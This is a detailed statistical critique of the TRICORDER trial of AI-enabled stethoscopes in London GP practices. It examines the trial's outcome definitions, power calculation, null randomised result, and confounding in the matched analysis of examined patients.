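An earlier trial also randomised primary care teams, giving some of them AI readings of ECGs. It included 120 teams and 22,641 patients, according to the review *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare*. Clinicians diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 2.1% of patients in the AI group and 1.6% in the usual-care group (odds ratio 1.32, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.61). A trial that randomises teams can therefore detect a benefit from this kind of algorithm. But the earlier trial had fewer than 200 patients per team, while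 TRICORDER counted thousands per practice, and clinicians never examined most of them with the device.

### The lack of blinding

TRICORDER could not blind participants to which treatment they were receiving, because clinicians and their patients could see whether the clinician had a new stethoscope. The steering committee was to review the interim results without knowing which group was which, but this could not affect what happened in the consulting room.

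Clinicians might have behaved differently because they knew their group. GPs who had just received a new device and training for a heart failure study might have looked harder for the disease, even in patients they never examined with the device, and been quicker to record a diagnosis. This is known as the Hawthorne effect, in which people act differently because they know someone is studying them. It would have raised detection in the device group and made the stethoscope look better than it was. Since detection did not rise, this bias cannot have created a false success in the main comparison.

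Taking part might also have prompted some control GPs to look harder for heart disease, which would narrow the gap between the groups, but this effect is probably smaller than the one in the other direction. Control practices knew that they were in a trial about heart disease, and the researchers asked clinicians in both groups to complete a questionnaire at the start about their confidence in detecting and managing it. One questionnaire is unlikely to have had much influence over a year of ordinary work, particularly as a heart failure diagnosis normally also requires a scan and a specialist's opinion.

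### Who paid, and Eko's part in the trial

Public bodies and charities paid for the trial. The main grant was an NIHR award of about £1.2 million from the Invention for Innovation programme. Kelshiker and colleagues say they won it in open competition after several stages of outside review. The abstract also lists the British Heart Foundation and Imperial Health Charity as funders. According to NIHR Imperial BRC's *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries*, the NIHR-funded research centre at Imperial also supported the work.

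According to the protocol, Eko Health was not involved in the trial's design, conduct, analysis, interpretation or reporting. The US accuracy study of the heart failure algorithm was not independent of the company in this way. The Health Research Authority record states that the local NHS organisations commissioned the stethoscopes, but it does not give the price or the terms.

O'Hare's launch announcement included material from Eko and quoted its chief executive, Connor Landgraf, who said the company was proud to partner with Imperial to "validate" its technology. In the same announcement, the researchers Bächtiger and Kelshiker called the technology "clinically effective" and said that using it in primary care could save £2,400 per patient. While the trial was running, NHS Digital projected savings of £100 million from introducing the device nationwide.

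The trial team had publicly committed themselves to the device before they had any results. That is another reason to trust the randomised comparison more than the comparison of examined patients, which depended on more of the team's choices. None of this is evidence that Eko influenced the analysis.

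## What counted as a detection, and how large an effect the trial could find

For TRICORDER's main outcome, a detection was the first diagnosis code for heart failure, of any type, in a patient's NHS records. Because this definition didn't use the stethoscope's readings, the researchers could count cases in the same way in the control practices, which had no readings. In the published abstract, Kelshiker and colleagues report the result as new diagnoses per 1,000 patient-years, so two people followed for six months each count the same as one person followed for a year.

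### The record database

The Discover-NOW database combines two sets of codes. GPs record diagnoses in SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary of clinical terms, and hospitals use ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. The database team links each patient's records by NHS number (Bottle, Cohen and colleagues, 2020, *How an electronic health record became a real-world research resource*). In June 2019, the database held 2.37 million patients from 365 practices, about 95% of the population of North West London. The database includes their admissions to hospitals anywhere in England.

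The dataset leaves out private care and patients who have opted out of sharing their records. In 2020 it also lacked the date each patient joined their practice, which makes it harder to tell new diagnoses from old ones. Someone who moves to London with long-standing heart failure may appear as a new case when their new GP enters their medical history. Lawson and colleagues excluded most such people from their national study by requiring five years' continuous registration before diagnosis. The TRICORDER abstract mentions no similar rule, though random allocation should have spread these cases fairly evenly between the groups.

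### From a positive reading to a code

In TRICORDER, a positive result from the AI stethoscope did not count as a detection on its own. For example, if a GP used it to examine a 74-year-old woman who gets breathless on the stairs, and the app showed a positive result for a reduced ejection fraction, the trial would not yet count a detection. This differs from how Nicholas Peters, the trial's senior investigator, described the technology in a statement quoted by Euronews (2025), in which he said that three heart conditions "can now be identified in one sitting".

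The GP orders a natriuretic peptide test, and the level is high. The woman has an echocardiogram and sees a specialist, who diagnoses heart failure and writes to the practice. The trial counts her as a detection once someone at the practice reads the letter and enters a code.

A patient with heart failure could go uncounted for several reasons. The GP might distrust the stethoscope's reading, or a misleadingly low blood test result might lead the GP to look for other causes. If the GP examined her in the eleventh month and she waited ten weeks for a scan, her diagnosis would be coded after the twelve-month count had closed. The practice might also file the specialist's letter without adding a diagnosis code.

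A correct positive reading may not lead to a heart failure code, even if the patient has every test. The algorithm checks only for weak pumping, but clinicians diagnose heart failure from symptoms and signs, supported by evidence that the heart is not working properly. A patient with an ejection fraction of 35% and no symptoms is a correct positive for the algorithm but may not be diagnosed with heart failure.

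A hospital might also admit a patient from a device-group practice for pneumonia, notice heart failure and list it on the discharge record. That patient counts as a detection in the device group even if no GP ever examined them with the AI stethoscope. Lawson and colleagues could not rule out that some codes were wrong, especially for patients with no confirmatory test on record. However, they found that patients with a heart failure code only in their GP record died at a much higher rate than the general population, and at a similar rate to those with hospital codes. Most of these codes therefore probably reflect serious illness.

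If the records in both groups miss one true case in five, the ratio between the groups stays the same but is estimated less precisely. Wrong codes, however, move the ratio towards 1. Suppose the control group has 80 correct codes and 20 wrong ones, and the device raises the number of correct codes by half, to 120. With the same 20 wrong codes, the device group has 140 codes, compared with 100 in the control group, so a true rise of 50% looks like 40%.

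### Diagnosis in the community or in hospital

The second main outcome compared the number of diagnoses made through a hospital admission with the number made in the community. This comparison could show a benefit even if the total number of diagnoses stayed the same. Out of every 100 new patients in North West London, about 68 used to be diagnosed through a hospital admission and 32 in the community. If GPs with the stethoscope found ten of those 68 before they were ill enough for hospital, the total would still be 100, but the ratio of hospital to community diagnoses would fall from 2.1 to 1.4.

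The trial documents differ on what counted as a hospital diagnosis. In the registry entry, Kelshiker and colleagues ask whether the device reduces diagnoses after an *emergency* admission, but the protocol and abstract refer to hospital admission in general. In the earlier study of this database by Bachtiger and colleagues, planned admissions counted as hospital diagnoses, and outpatient diagnoses that first appeared in the GP record counted as community ones. If TRICORDER used the same rules, a patient first coded with heart failure during a planned admission for a hip replacement counted as a hospital diagnosis. A breathless patient whose GP already suspected heart failure would also have counted as one if she was admitted as an emergency while waiting for her scan.

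A stethoscope in a GP's surgery could not have prevented all of these hospital diagnoses. Bachtiger and colleagues point out that a heart attack or other sudden illness often brings on heart failure, and that such cases are not missed opportunities for a GP to diagnose it earlier.

### The secondary outcomes

Atrial fibrillation, a secondary outcome, can be diagnosed and coded sooner than heart failure because a standard ECG can confirm it. Valve disease, another secondary outcome, involves the same wait for an echocardiogram as heart failure. Bottle and colleagues found that 1.0% of patients in the database had atrial fibrillation recorded, compared with 1.8% nationally, although the two populations were similar in age and sex. Missing codes may explain some of that gap.

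In the protocol, Kelshiker and colleagues also planned to compare costs, the use of diagnostic tests, prescriptions of recommended medicines, new implants of certain pacemakers and defibrillators, and the number of healthy days patients spent at home. The abstract gives no results for these. It lists the stethoscope's accuracy as a secondary outcome, though the protocol's list of outcomes did not include it.

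A rise in diagnoses would not have shown that the algorithms were accurate. Florian Klinglmueller, commenting on StatsChat, thought it strange to judge a diagnostic tool by a rate ratio, since diagnosing people by the roll of a die would also raise the number of diagnoses. Lumley agreed that the main outcome should probably have been a measure of accuracy. The die comparison is inexact, because a positive reading in TRICORDER did not produce a code by itself, but a device that flagged patients at random would still prompt GPs to order more tests, which would find more disease.

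Klinglmueller also reported that the paper puts the stethoscope's sensitivity between 20% and 40% and its specificity above 90%, but could not find how the researchers had established who had each disease. If they relied on codes, they would have counted patients with undiagnosed disease as healthy.

### Why the outcome covered all heart failure

The trial counted every type of heart failure, although the protocol's stated objective was earlier diagnosis of heart failure with reduced ejection fraction, the type the algorithm screens for. Kelshiker and colleagues gave three reasons for this choice.

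Their strongest reason was that clinicians code the types of heart failure inconsistently and often record no type at all, so counting only codes for reduced ejection fraction would have missed many real cases. Bachtiger and colleagues had found the same problem in this database, and Lawson and colleagues had no ejection fractions in their national data.

The researchers also expected that taking part might lead GPs to find more heart failure of all types, and they wanted to capture that effect. Using all the codes also avoided a manual review of patients' notes, which would have been slow and expensive and made the method harder to use on a large scale.

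This choice made any effect of the device harder to detect. If half of new diagnoses involve a reduced ejection fraction and the device affects only that half, those diagnoses must rise by 20% to raise the total by 10%.

Trials of AI readings of ECGs have used an outcome closer to what their algorithms detect. Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, pooled three of these trials, with 37,467 participants. AI readings raised the number of cases of low ejection fraction found, and confirmed by echocardiogram, by 36% (95% confidence interval 12% to 64%). The three trials, which include the earlier one of 120 primary care teams, counted only people eligible for the AI test, so TRICORDER's result does not directly contradict theirs.

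### The power calculation

Power is the chance that a trial will find a statistically significant difference if a true difference of a given size exists. Kelshiker and colleagues assumed that usual care would produce 0.62 new heart failure diagnoses per 1,000 patients a year. They calculated that the trial would have over 80% power if the stethoscope raised the rate to 0.79.

The protocol gives the relative increase from 0.62 to 0.79 as 22%, but it is 27%. The difference of 0.17 is 27% of the starting rate and 22% of the higher one.

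The number of patients is a more serious problem. The researchers expected each practice to examine at least 60 patients a year with the stethoscope, so they calculated 6,000 patients for each group of 100 practices. At 0.62 diagnoses per 1,000 patients, a group would have about four diagnoses a year, and at 0.79 about five, a difference too small for any analysis to detect reliably.

If patients in the same practice were no more alike than other patients, a standard approximation for the number needed in each group would be:

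n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₁ + r₂) ÷ (r₂ − r₁)²

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two yearly rates, 0.00062 and 0.00079, while 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. The formula gives about 383,000 patients per group, each followed for a year.

| | Patients | Diagnoses a year at 0.62 per 1,000 | Diagnoses a year at 0.79 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One practice, at the protocol's average size | 8,500 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
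| One group, as the protocol describes it | 6,000 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| One group, by the formula | 383,000 | 237 | 303 |
| Device group, as randomised | 701,933 | 435 | 555 |

The calculation seems to mix two populations. The rate of 0.62 appears to describe patients in general, but the 6,000 are patients a GP chose to examine, who would be much more likely to have heart failure.

The assumed rate of 0.62 diagnoses per 1,000 patients was also too low. Bachtiger and colleagues had found 34,208 new diagnoses over six years among about 2.5 million people in the same database, or roughly 2.3 per 1,000 a year. The trial's own total was about 2.1 per 1,000 registered patients, based on Medcalf's case counts. The protocol's target, a rise from about 17 to 22 diagnoses per practice, also points to a higher rate. In a practice of 8,500 patients, 17 diagnoses is 2.0 per 1,000, more than three times the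 assumed rate.

### How much the grouping of patients mattered

The last input was the intracluster correlation coefficient (ICC), which measures how similar patients in the same practice are. An ICC of 0 means they are no more similar than patients from different practices. Statisticians adjust for this similarity using the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of patients per practice. Dividing the number of patients by the design effect gives the number of independent patients who would provide the same information.

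Kelshiker and colleagues assumed an intracluster correlation (ICC) of 0.01. With 60 patients per practice, this gives a design effect of 1.59, a modest loss of information. But the main analysis used whole practice lists, which averaged about 7,600 patients. With the same ICC, the design effect would be about 77, and 1.55 million patients would provide only about as much information as 20,000 unrelated ones.

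An ICC of 0.01 is implausibly high for such a rare diagnosis. With an average rate of 0.62 per 1,000, it would mean that practices' underlying rates had a standard deviation of about 2.5 per 1,000. The protocol's figure comes from the earlier cluster trial of AI readings of ECGs, described in *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare*, but Ahmed and colleagues give that trial's ICC as 0.0017. The outcome in that trial was also much more common, at around 2% of patients, so neither value transfers easily to TRICORDER.

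The published result shows that clustering reduced precision only slightly. The confidence interval around the rate ratio of 0.94 was 0.86 to 1.02. With the same number of cases, it would have been about 0.88 to 1.01 with no clustering and roughly 0.5 to 1.7 with an ICC of 0.01.

A trial with that precision has an 80% chance of finding a true rise of about 13%. It could easily miss a smaller rise, but would almost never miss the 27% rise in the protocol, so the planning mistakes did not leave TRICORDER too small for its target. In an average device practice, a 13% rise is about two extra diagnoses a year. If GPs examined the expected 60 patients, about one in thirty of those patients would have to receive a diagnosis they would not otherwise have had that year.

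### The planned analysis and the published one

Kelshiker and colleagues planned to analyse the outcomes with mixed-effects logistic regression. Logistic regression models whether each patient had a new diagnosis and compares the groups by their odds, which are the chance of a diagnosis divided by the chance of none. The mixed-effects version gives each practice its own baseline, to account for similarities between patients of the same practice.

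The published result is a rate ratio instead of an odds ratio. The two measures are almost equal for a diagnosis this rare. With 0.79 and 0.62 diagnoses per 1,000 patients, both are 1.27. They differ mainly in how they handle time. A basic yes-or-no analysis treats a patient who moved away after a month like one who stayed all year, but a rate counts only the time each patient was observed. The abstract does not explain the change or name the statistical model behind the rate ratio. The change is very unlikely to have hidden a substantial benefit.

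The researchers planned to take patients' baseline data from the date when each practice first used an AI stethoscope, but the protocol gives no equivalent date for control practices, which never used one. The power calculation covered only the number of diagnoses, not where clinicians made them. With two main outcomes, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive can approach 10%. The protocol mentions no correction for this, but a correction would not have changed the findings because neither outcome showed a significant difference.

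### The interim review

The steering committee was to review the trial six months after the first practice joined. Besides the main outcomes, it would check GP appointments, emergency visits, unplanned admissions and data quality. The power calculation assumed 60 examinations per practice per year, or five a month. If practices averaged fewer than five recordings a month, the committee would treat this as a problem requiring action. It could then arrange interviews with frequent and infrequent users, or move stethoscopes to newly recruited practices.

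The committee could not stop the trial for lack of effect at six months, because diagnoses take time to appear in the records. If there was no significant difference by then, it would look again at twelve months and could then end the trial as futile. The first review was due at the end of April 2024, about three weeks before the last practice joined. That review could have shown whether clinicians were using the device, but very little about whether they were finding more heart failure.

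## The randomised comparison: heart failure detection did not rise

Over twelve months, 1,342 patients in the device practices and 1,984 in the control practices received a new heart failure diagnosis, according to Medcalf. In the intention-to-treat analysis, Kelshiker and colleagues found a 6% lower rate of diagnosis in the device practices (incidence rate ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02).

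If the device made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in six. The result is weak evidence that the stethoscope reduced detection. A real fall is possible, since a GP who sees a negative reading might put off a blood test the patient needed, but chance is the simpler explanation.

### Why the case counts give a different ratio

Medcalf described the two groups' detection rates as similar and gave both case counts, but not the number of patients in each group. The control count is 48% higher, partly because the control practices had more patients. Dividing each count by the number of registered patients in that group adjusts for the difference in size.

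| | AI stethoscope | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| New heart failure diagnoses | 1,342 | 1,984 |
| Registered patients | 701,933 | 851,242 |
| Diagnoses per 1,000 registered patients | 1.91 | 2.33 |
| Average diagnoses per practice | 14.0 | 18.2 |

The ratio of these crude rates is 0.82, while the published figure is 0.94. A confidence interval that treats every patient as independent would run from 0.77 to 0.88, so anyone working from the press figures could conclude that the stethoscope cut detection by 18% and that chance did not explain the reduction. The difference between 0.82 and 0.94 is much too large to be rounding, and the abstract gives no reason for it.

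Time at risk could account for some of the gap between the crude ratio of 0.82 and the published 0.94, because the published rates are per patient-year and the crude ones are per registered patient. For time alone to explain the whole gap, the average patient in the device group would need about 13% less observation, or 10.5 months for every 12 in the control group. Patients moving house would not normally create such a large difference between two randomly allocated groups, but different starting dates might. The device group would have had less time if, for example, the team counted control practices from randomisation and device practices from their first AI examination, and stopped both counts on the same day. Nothing in the abstract confirms this.

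Adjusting for differences between patients could also change the ratio, but the abstract mentions no adjustment of the main result. In the protocol, Kelshiker and colleagues planned to use factors such as deprivation and staffing only in sensitivity and subgroup analyses. Adjusting for age would probably move the ratio further from 0.94, because the device group was slightly older.

Allowing for clustering usually affects the width of the interval, but it can also change the ratio. In the crude calculation, a practice with 30,000 patients counts ten times as much as one with 3,000. The protocol's mixed-effects model would weight practices more evenly. If a few large control practices had unusually many diagnoses because they looked after several care homes, they would raise the crude control rate by more than they would affect the model's estimate. The abstract does not name the model the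 researchers finally used.

Of these three explanations, only the use of patient-years is confirmed for the published analysis. The published ratio is still the better estimate because, unlike the crude ratio, it accounts for observation time. Both ratios are below 1, so neither is evidence that the device increased detection.

### How large a benefit remains possible

TRICORDER's interval is narrow enough to be informative, whereas many trials without a significant result are too small to settle the question. On StatsChat, Lumley pointed out that the interval "tops out at a 2% increase" and called the result evidence against a meaningful benefit for heart failure detection.

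A 2% increase would be about 26 extra diagnoses a year across the 96 device practices, or one for every four practices. The protocol's target was about five extra in each practice. The true increase could lie outside the 95% interval, but even a 99% interval calculated from the same figures would end at about 5%. Both intervals end well below the 27% rise that the trial was designed to find.

This limit applies to giving volunteer practices the stethoscope, training and guideline, and letting clinicians use the device as much or as little as they liked. The stethoscope may still be able to detect heart disease, because a failure at any step between the consultation and the recording of a diagnosis code, including a GP not using the device, could produce the same ratio. Medcalf attributed the result mainly to inconsistent use. Even if that is right, practices given the device did not find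 appreciably more heart failure.

The limit is slightly looser for heart failure with a reduced ejection fraction, at about 4%, assuming that this type makes up half of new diagnoses and that the device does not change detection of other types.

The researchers originally planned to count diagnoses for longer than the 12 months covered by the published analysis. The registry entry, as copied by Syfrah, gives a time frame of 24 months for both main outcomes, and the protocol describes an enrolment of 18 months. The last practice joined in May 2024, so a full 24 months of data could not have existed before May 2026, four months after publication. The result was not favourable, so readers have less reason to suspect that the researchers shortened the follow-up to get a better one.

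A second year of data would include patients whom GPs flagged late in the first year and who were still waiting for a scan, but it might not show a larger benefit. If the stethoscope mainly brings diagnoses forward, the extra cases should appear early. The gap between the groups would then shrink as doctors in the control practices diagnosed similar patients later.

### Place of diagnosis, atrial fibrillation and valve disease

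Kelshiker and colleagues found no significant difference in either community or hospital diagnoses. This breakdown matters because an unchanged total could hide a shift towards earlier diagnosis. The abstract gives only "p>0.05" for this outcome, with no ratio or confidence interval.

The trial could have missed a small shift from hospital to community diagnosis. In the team's earlier study of the same database, 68% of diagnoses came through a hospital admission. If the same share applied here, the control practices had about 1,350 hospital diagnoses and 635 community ones, and the device practices had about 915 and 430. By a rough calculation that ignores clustering, the trial would almost certainly have detected a shift of ten patients in every hundred and would probably have detected a shift of five, but could easily have missed a shift of two or three. The evidence against a small shift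 is therefore weaker than the evidence against a rise in total diagnoses.

Detection of atrial fibrillation and valve disease did not rise significantly either, according to Hinze's account of the full paper. The abstract gives the randomised result only for heart failure. Hinze does not give the ratios or their intervals, so the ratios could be very close to 1 or show a sizeable increase that the trial measured imprecisely. These two results therefore rule out much less than the heart failure result does.

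If waiting for echocardiograms had been the main obstacle, diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, which do not depend on one, should have risen more clearly than heart failure diagnoses. Going by Hinze's summary, they did not, which suggests that the main obstacle was something else.

### How the result compares with other trials

In *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (August 2026), Ong, Ang and colleagues reviewed 31 randomised trials of AI in heart and circulatory disease and pooled the four that measured detection of heart failure or a low ejection fraction. The combined risk ratio was 1.22 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 2.14), which is compatible with anything from a 30% fall in detection to slightly more than a doubling.

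| Trial | People counted | What counted as a case | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2021 | 22,641 adults having a routine ECG | Ejection fraction of 50% or less within 90 days | Odds ratio 1.32 (1.08–1.61) |
| Taiwan, 2025 | 13,631 hospital patients | Ejection fraction of 50% or less within 30 days | Hazard ratio 1.50 (1.11–2.03) |
| Nigeria, 2024 | 1,195 pregnant or recently pregnant women | Ejection fraction below 50% | Odds ratio 2.12 (1.05–4.27) |
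| TRICORDER, 2026 | 1,553,175 registered patients | Any new heart failure code | Rate ratio 0.94 (0.86–1.02) |

(Some reviews give the lower limit for the US trial as 1.01, among them Jain, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*. The figure of 1.08 fits better with the trial's p-value of 0.007.)

Ong and colleagues report an I² of 90%, which means that an estimated 90% of the variation between the trials' results is due to real differences between the trials instead of chance. This is because of TRICORDER. Without it, I² falls to 0% and the pooled ratio rises from 1.22 to 1.36 (1.00 to 1.85). Ahmed and colleagues obtained the same 1.36 from the same three remaining trials, with a narrower interval because they used a different statistical method. Since 1.22 is an average of three trials that found more disease and one that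 did not, it is a poor prediction of the result in any particular setting.

Ong and colleagues also seem to have pooled TRICORDER's crude ratio of 0.82, not the published 0.94. Their combined groups contain 720,933 and 869,709 people. Subtracting the other three trials' participants leaves exactly TRICORDER's two list sizes, and the remaining case counts match too. Using the crude ratio exaggerates the disagreement between the trials, but I² would still be around 80% with 0.94. The pooled ratio would rise slightly.

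Their summary table contains a separate mistake. It lists case counts from all four trials but gives the ratio of 1.36, which excludes TRICORDER. A reader who relied on the table would think the evidence including TRICORDER pointed to a 36% rise.

The main text of the review does not give TRICORDER's rating for risk of bias. Ong and colleagues identify only the US trial in this pool as high risk, which implies that they rated TRICORDER "low risk" or "some concerns". Such ratings depend partly on the reviewer, and Jain and colleagues rated the same US trial "some concerns". The lack of blinding, a common worry in these trials, could have inflated the benefit in the other three but does not readily explain TRICORDER's result.

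A more important difference is that TRICORDER counted everyone on a practice's list, not just people eligible for an AI test. About 0.23% of its control patients were diagnosed with heart failure in a year, while 1.6% of the US trial's usual-care patients were diagnosed with low ejection fraction within 90 days. The same benefit among the people tested would therefore change the overall rate much less in TRICORDER.

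The Nigerian trial used the equipment most similar to TRICORDER's, a digital stethoscope with AI. But the researchers gave every woman in the AI group both the AI test and an echocardiogram. They counted a case in that group only if the AI had flagged it, which limits the advantage of the additional scans. Their result suggests that an AI stethoscope can increase detection when everyone is examined and scanned. TRICORDER tested whether detection rises when GPs have the device and decide when to use it.

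The way clinicians received the results may also matter. In *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!*, Pillay contrasts TRICORDER with the US trial, where the software analysed ECGs that patients were already having and put an alert in their electronic records, so clinicians did not have to remember to use a new device. Pillay concludes that the difference between the trials is "a story of integration". That is plausible, but the trials also differed in their patients, outcomes and kind of ECG, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of integration.

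Alerts built from existing records do not always increase diagnoses either. Jain and colleagues describe a primary care trial of software that searched patients' records for signs of dementia. With the software alone, 10.3% of patients received a dementia diagnosis, compared with 12.4% under usual care (adjusted odds ratio 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.11). When the researchers added a patient questionnaire, the figure rose to 15.4% (adjusted odds ratio 1.31, 1.05 to 1.64).

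## Detection among patients who were examined: the reported gains

Patients examined with the AI stethoscope received new diagnoses of each of the three conditions more often than similar patients in the control practices. On StatsChat, Lumley quotes the detection ratios from the *Lancet* abstract. At least one online copy of the abstract omits the sentence with these ratios and keeps only the conclusion that use of the device was "independently associated" with higher detection.

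| Condition | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval | Estimated diagnoses, examined against controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 2.33 | 1.28–4.26 | 35 against 15 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 3.45 | 2.24–5.32 | 91 against 26 |
| Valve disease | 1.92 | 1.09–3.40 | 35 against 18 |

The last column shows roughly how many diagnoses would produce each ratio and interval if the two groups were the same size, had equal follow-up and consisted of unrelated patients. These figures are calculated, not published counts. Similarities between patients of the same practice widen an interval, so the real counts may be higher.

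All three intervals lie above 1, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gains, especially for atrial fibrillation. But the intervals are wide, and the heart failure data are compatible with anything from a 28% increase to more than a quadrupling. The lower end of the interval for valve disease is close to 1.

A large ratio can also reflect a small absolute difference. The analysis covered about half of the people examined, perhaps 6,000 patients. If so, about six in every 1,000 examined patients received a new heart failure diagnosis, compared with two or three in every 1,000 controls. Even if the device caused the whole difference, clinicians examined about 300 patients for each extra diagnosis.

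The ratio of 2.33 compares how often new heart failure codes appeared in two groups of patients, most of whom did not have heart failure. The BBC reported that people with heart failure were "2.33 times more likely to have it detected", which would be true only if undiagnosed heart failure were equally common in both groups. Suppose 100 of 1,000 examined patients and 50 of 1,000 controls have undiagnosed heart failure, and doctors find half the cases in each group. The examined patients then have 50 diagnoses and the controls 25, a ratio of 2, even though a person with heart failure had the same chance of a diagnosis in either group.

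### Who was compared with whom

Dougherty explained to Hinze that the examined patients all had at least one AI stethoscope examination. The controls were patients at the control practices who had at least one face-to-face consultation. According to Lumley, the researchers used equal numbers of examined and control patients, and the control patients did not necessarily have a stethoscope examination of any kind.

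Requiring controls to have had a consultation excludes people who never see a GP and so have little chance of a diagnosis, but it still includes people who came about a sore knee. A fairer comparison would use control patients whose GP had listened to their heart, but GPs probably seldom enter a code for that, so those patients would be hard to find in a database of codes.

The analysis left out about half of the examined patients because the researchers lacked the information to link them to their health records. If the missing patients were a random half, their absence would mainly make the estimates less precise. But clinicians may have entered a patient's details more carefully when the result worried them, in which case the linked group would contain too many of the people likely to receive a diagnosis. In a hypothetical example, GPs make 12,000 recordings, of which 1,800 are positive,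 and enter full details for all the positive ones but only 4,200 of the rest. Positive results then make up 30% of the 6,000 linked recordings, compared with 15% of all recordings. Lumley does not report how the linked patients compared with the others.

In Imperial's statement, Medcalf called these results "subgroup analyses". A subgroup analysis usually compares the same kind of patient, such as everyone over 75, in both randomised groups, which keeps the benefit of random allocation. In TRICORDER, the examined patients were all in one group, so the researchers had to construct a comparison group.

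### How propensity matching works

Pillay describes the controls as propensity-matched. A propensity score is the estimated probability that a person with certain characteristics belongs to one group instead of the other. Here, the groups would be examined patients and eligible patients from control practices.

In a typical analysis of this kind, the researchers:

1. Choose characteristics that the records contain for everyone, such as age, sex and existing illnesses.
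2. Fit a statistical model, usually a logistic regression, that uses those characteristics to estimate each person's score.
3. Pair each examined patient with the control patient whose score is closest, and reject pairs whose scores are too far apart.
4. Check that the matched groups are similar, on average, in each characteristic.
5. Compare the rates of diagnosis.

Matching patients on a single score is more practical than matching them on every characteristic. Ten yes-or-no characteristics have 1,024 possible combinations, so many examined patients would have no exact match. The example below illustrates the method with invented patients.

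| Pair | Group | Age | High blood pressure | Kidney disease | Score | Breathless that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Examined | 78 | Yes | Yes | 0.62 | Yes |
| 1 | Control | 80 | Yes | Yes | 0.63 | No |
| 2 | Examined | 66 | Yes | No | 0.35 | Yes |
| 2 | Control | 61 | No | Yes | 0.36 | No |
| 3 | Examined | 41 | No | No | 0.08 | No |
| 3 | Control | 40 | No | No | 0.08 | No |

The two patients in pair 2 have different illnesses but nearly the same score. Over thousands of pairs, such differences should roughly cancel out. Differences in breathlessness may not, because in this example the GPs typed it into their notes without entering a code, so the model could not use it. Two of the three examined patients were breathless and none of the controls were. Checking the averages for age, blood pressure and kidney disease would not reveal this imbalance.

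Klinglmueller, commenting on StatsChat, quotes the paper as stating that the patients examined with the AI stethoscope were older and more often had high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease. He doubts how far propensity scores can correct for this. They can correct for much of the difference in those three characteristics, which are normally in the records. But the differences also show that clinicians were choosing sicker patients, who probably differed in unrecorded ways too.

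The abstract does not list the characteristics the researchers matched on. If these included codes for breathlessness or swollen ankles, matching would remove part of the difference in symptoms. It would still not account for how ill a patient looked or how worried the GP was.

### Whether the stethoscope caused the extra diagnoses

The argument for a real benefit has three premises and a conclusion:

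1. Examined patients received more new diagnoses than their matched controls.
2. Without the device, the examined patients would have received diagnoses at the same rate as those controls.
3. The diagnoses followed from the examinations.
4. Therefore, the device caused the extra diagnoses.

The examined patients almost certainly received more diagnoses. The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that, without the AI stethoscope, they would have been diagnosed at the same rate as the controls. GPs use a stethoscope when a patient is breathless or has swollen ankles, and those patients are more likely to have heart failure whichever stethoscope the GP uses. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope detects three heart conditions in 15 seconds* (2025) described the people examined as having breathlessness, fatigue or swelling. The trial did not require symptoms, but if that description is roughly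 right, the examined patients were very different from people who had only seen a GP.

A fairly small hidden difference between the groups could produce the heart failure result. By the estimate above, the examined patients had about 20 more heart failure diagnoses than the controls. Taylor and colleagues found that 9.4% of patients were diagnosed after a natriuretic peptide test. At that rate, ordinary care would diagnose about 20 of every 210 patients whom GPs already suspected enough to test. So if the examined group contained 210 more such patients than the control group, or about 3.5% of 6,000, a useless device would appear to more than double detection. If the real counts of diagnoses were twice the estimate, the difference would have to be about 7%.

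The larger ratio for atrial fibrillation could reflect a real benefit, since the device records an ECG on the spot and the condition is easy to see on one. But it could also reflect which patients GPs chose to examine with the device, since a GP who feels an irregular pulse has a particular reason to use a stethoscope with a built-in ECG. In a control practice, the same GP would order an ordinary ECG and find the same disease. Similarly, a GP who hears a murmur through an ordinary stethoscope might use the AI one for a second opinion.

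A diagnosis that came after an examination did not necessarily result from it. For example, a patient with a high blood test result might see her GP again while waiting for a heart scan. If the GP uses the AI stethoscope at that visit and the scan later confirms heart failure, the patient counts as examined and newly diagnosed, although the investigation was already under way.

Lumley accepts that the difference could be a real benefit, but objects that "we no longer really have randomised evidence on that question", because the result depends on how similar the researchers could make the two sets of patients. Nobody can identify the patients in the control practices whom GPs would have examined with the device if it had been available.

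In the abstract, Kelshiker and colleagues conclude that use of the stethoscope was "independently associated" with higher detection. In statistics, this means that the association remained after the analysis allowed for the other factors it included. The phrase is accurate, but readers can easily take it to mean that the device itself caused the higher detection. An association can be independent of age and blood pressure yet still be due to breathlessness.

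The device probably has some real effect on detection. The algorithms can recognise disease, and an unexpected positive result gives a GP grounds to order a blood test that day. In earlier randomised trials, AI readings of ECGs also helped clinicians find more patients with a low ejection fraction. Dougherty, who has no evident stake in the device, told Hinze that the matched results suggest it can support diagnosis in everyday practice if clinicians use it consistently.

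Whether the effect could be as large as 2.33 depends on how much heart failure GPs would have found anyway. Let *d* be the share of undiagnosed cases among the examined patients that usual care would have found within the year, and *s* the share of the remaining cases that the device detects. If every correct positive result led to a diagnosis, the ratio would be:

ratio = (d + s × (1 − d)) ÷ d

If *s* is 39%, the earlier estimate of the share of all heart failure that the algorithm would flag, then *d* must be about 23% to give a ratio of 2.33. GPs without the device would have had to miss more than three-quarters of the heart failure in patients whose hearts they had chosen to listen to. If *s* is 20%, the bottom of the range that Klinglmueller reported for the stethoscope's sensitivity, they would have had to miss 87%.

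A ratio of 1.28, the lower end of the interval, is easier to believe. With *s* at 39%, it requires GPs to miss only about 42% of cases. The device may well have helped find heart failure in some of the people examined, but the true ratio was probably smaller than 2.33.

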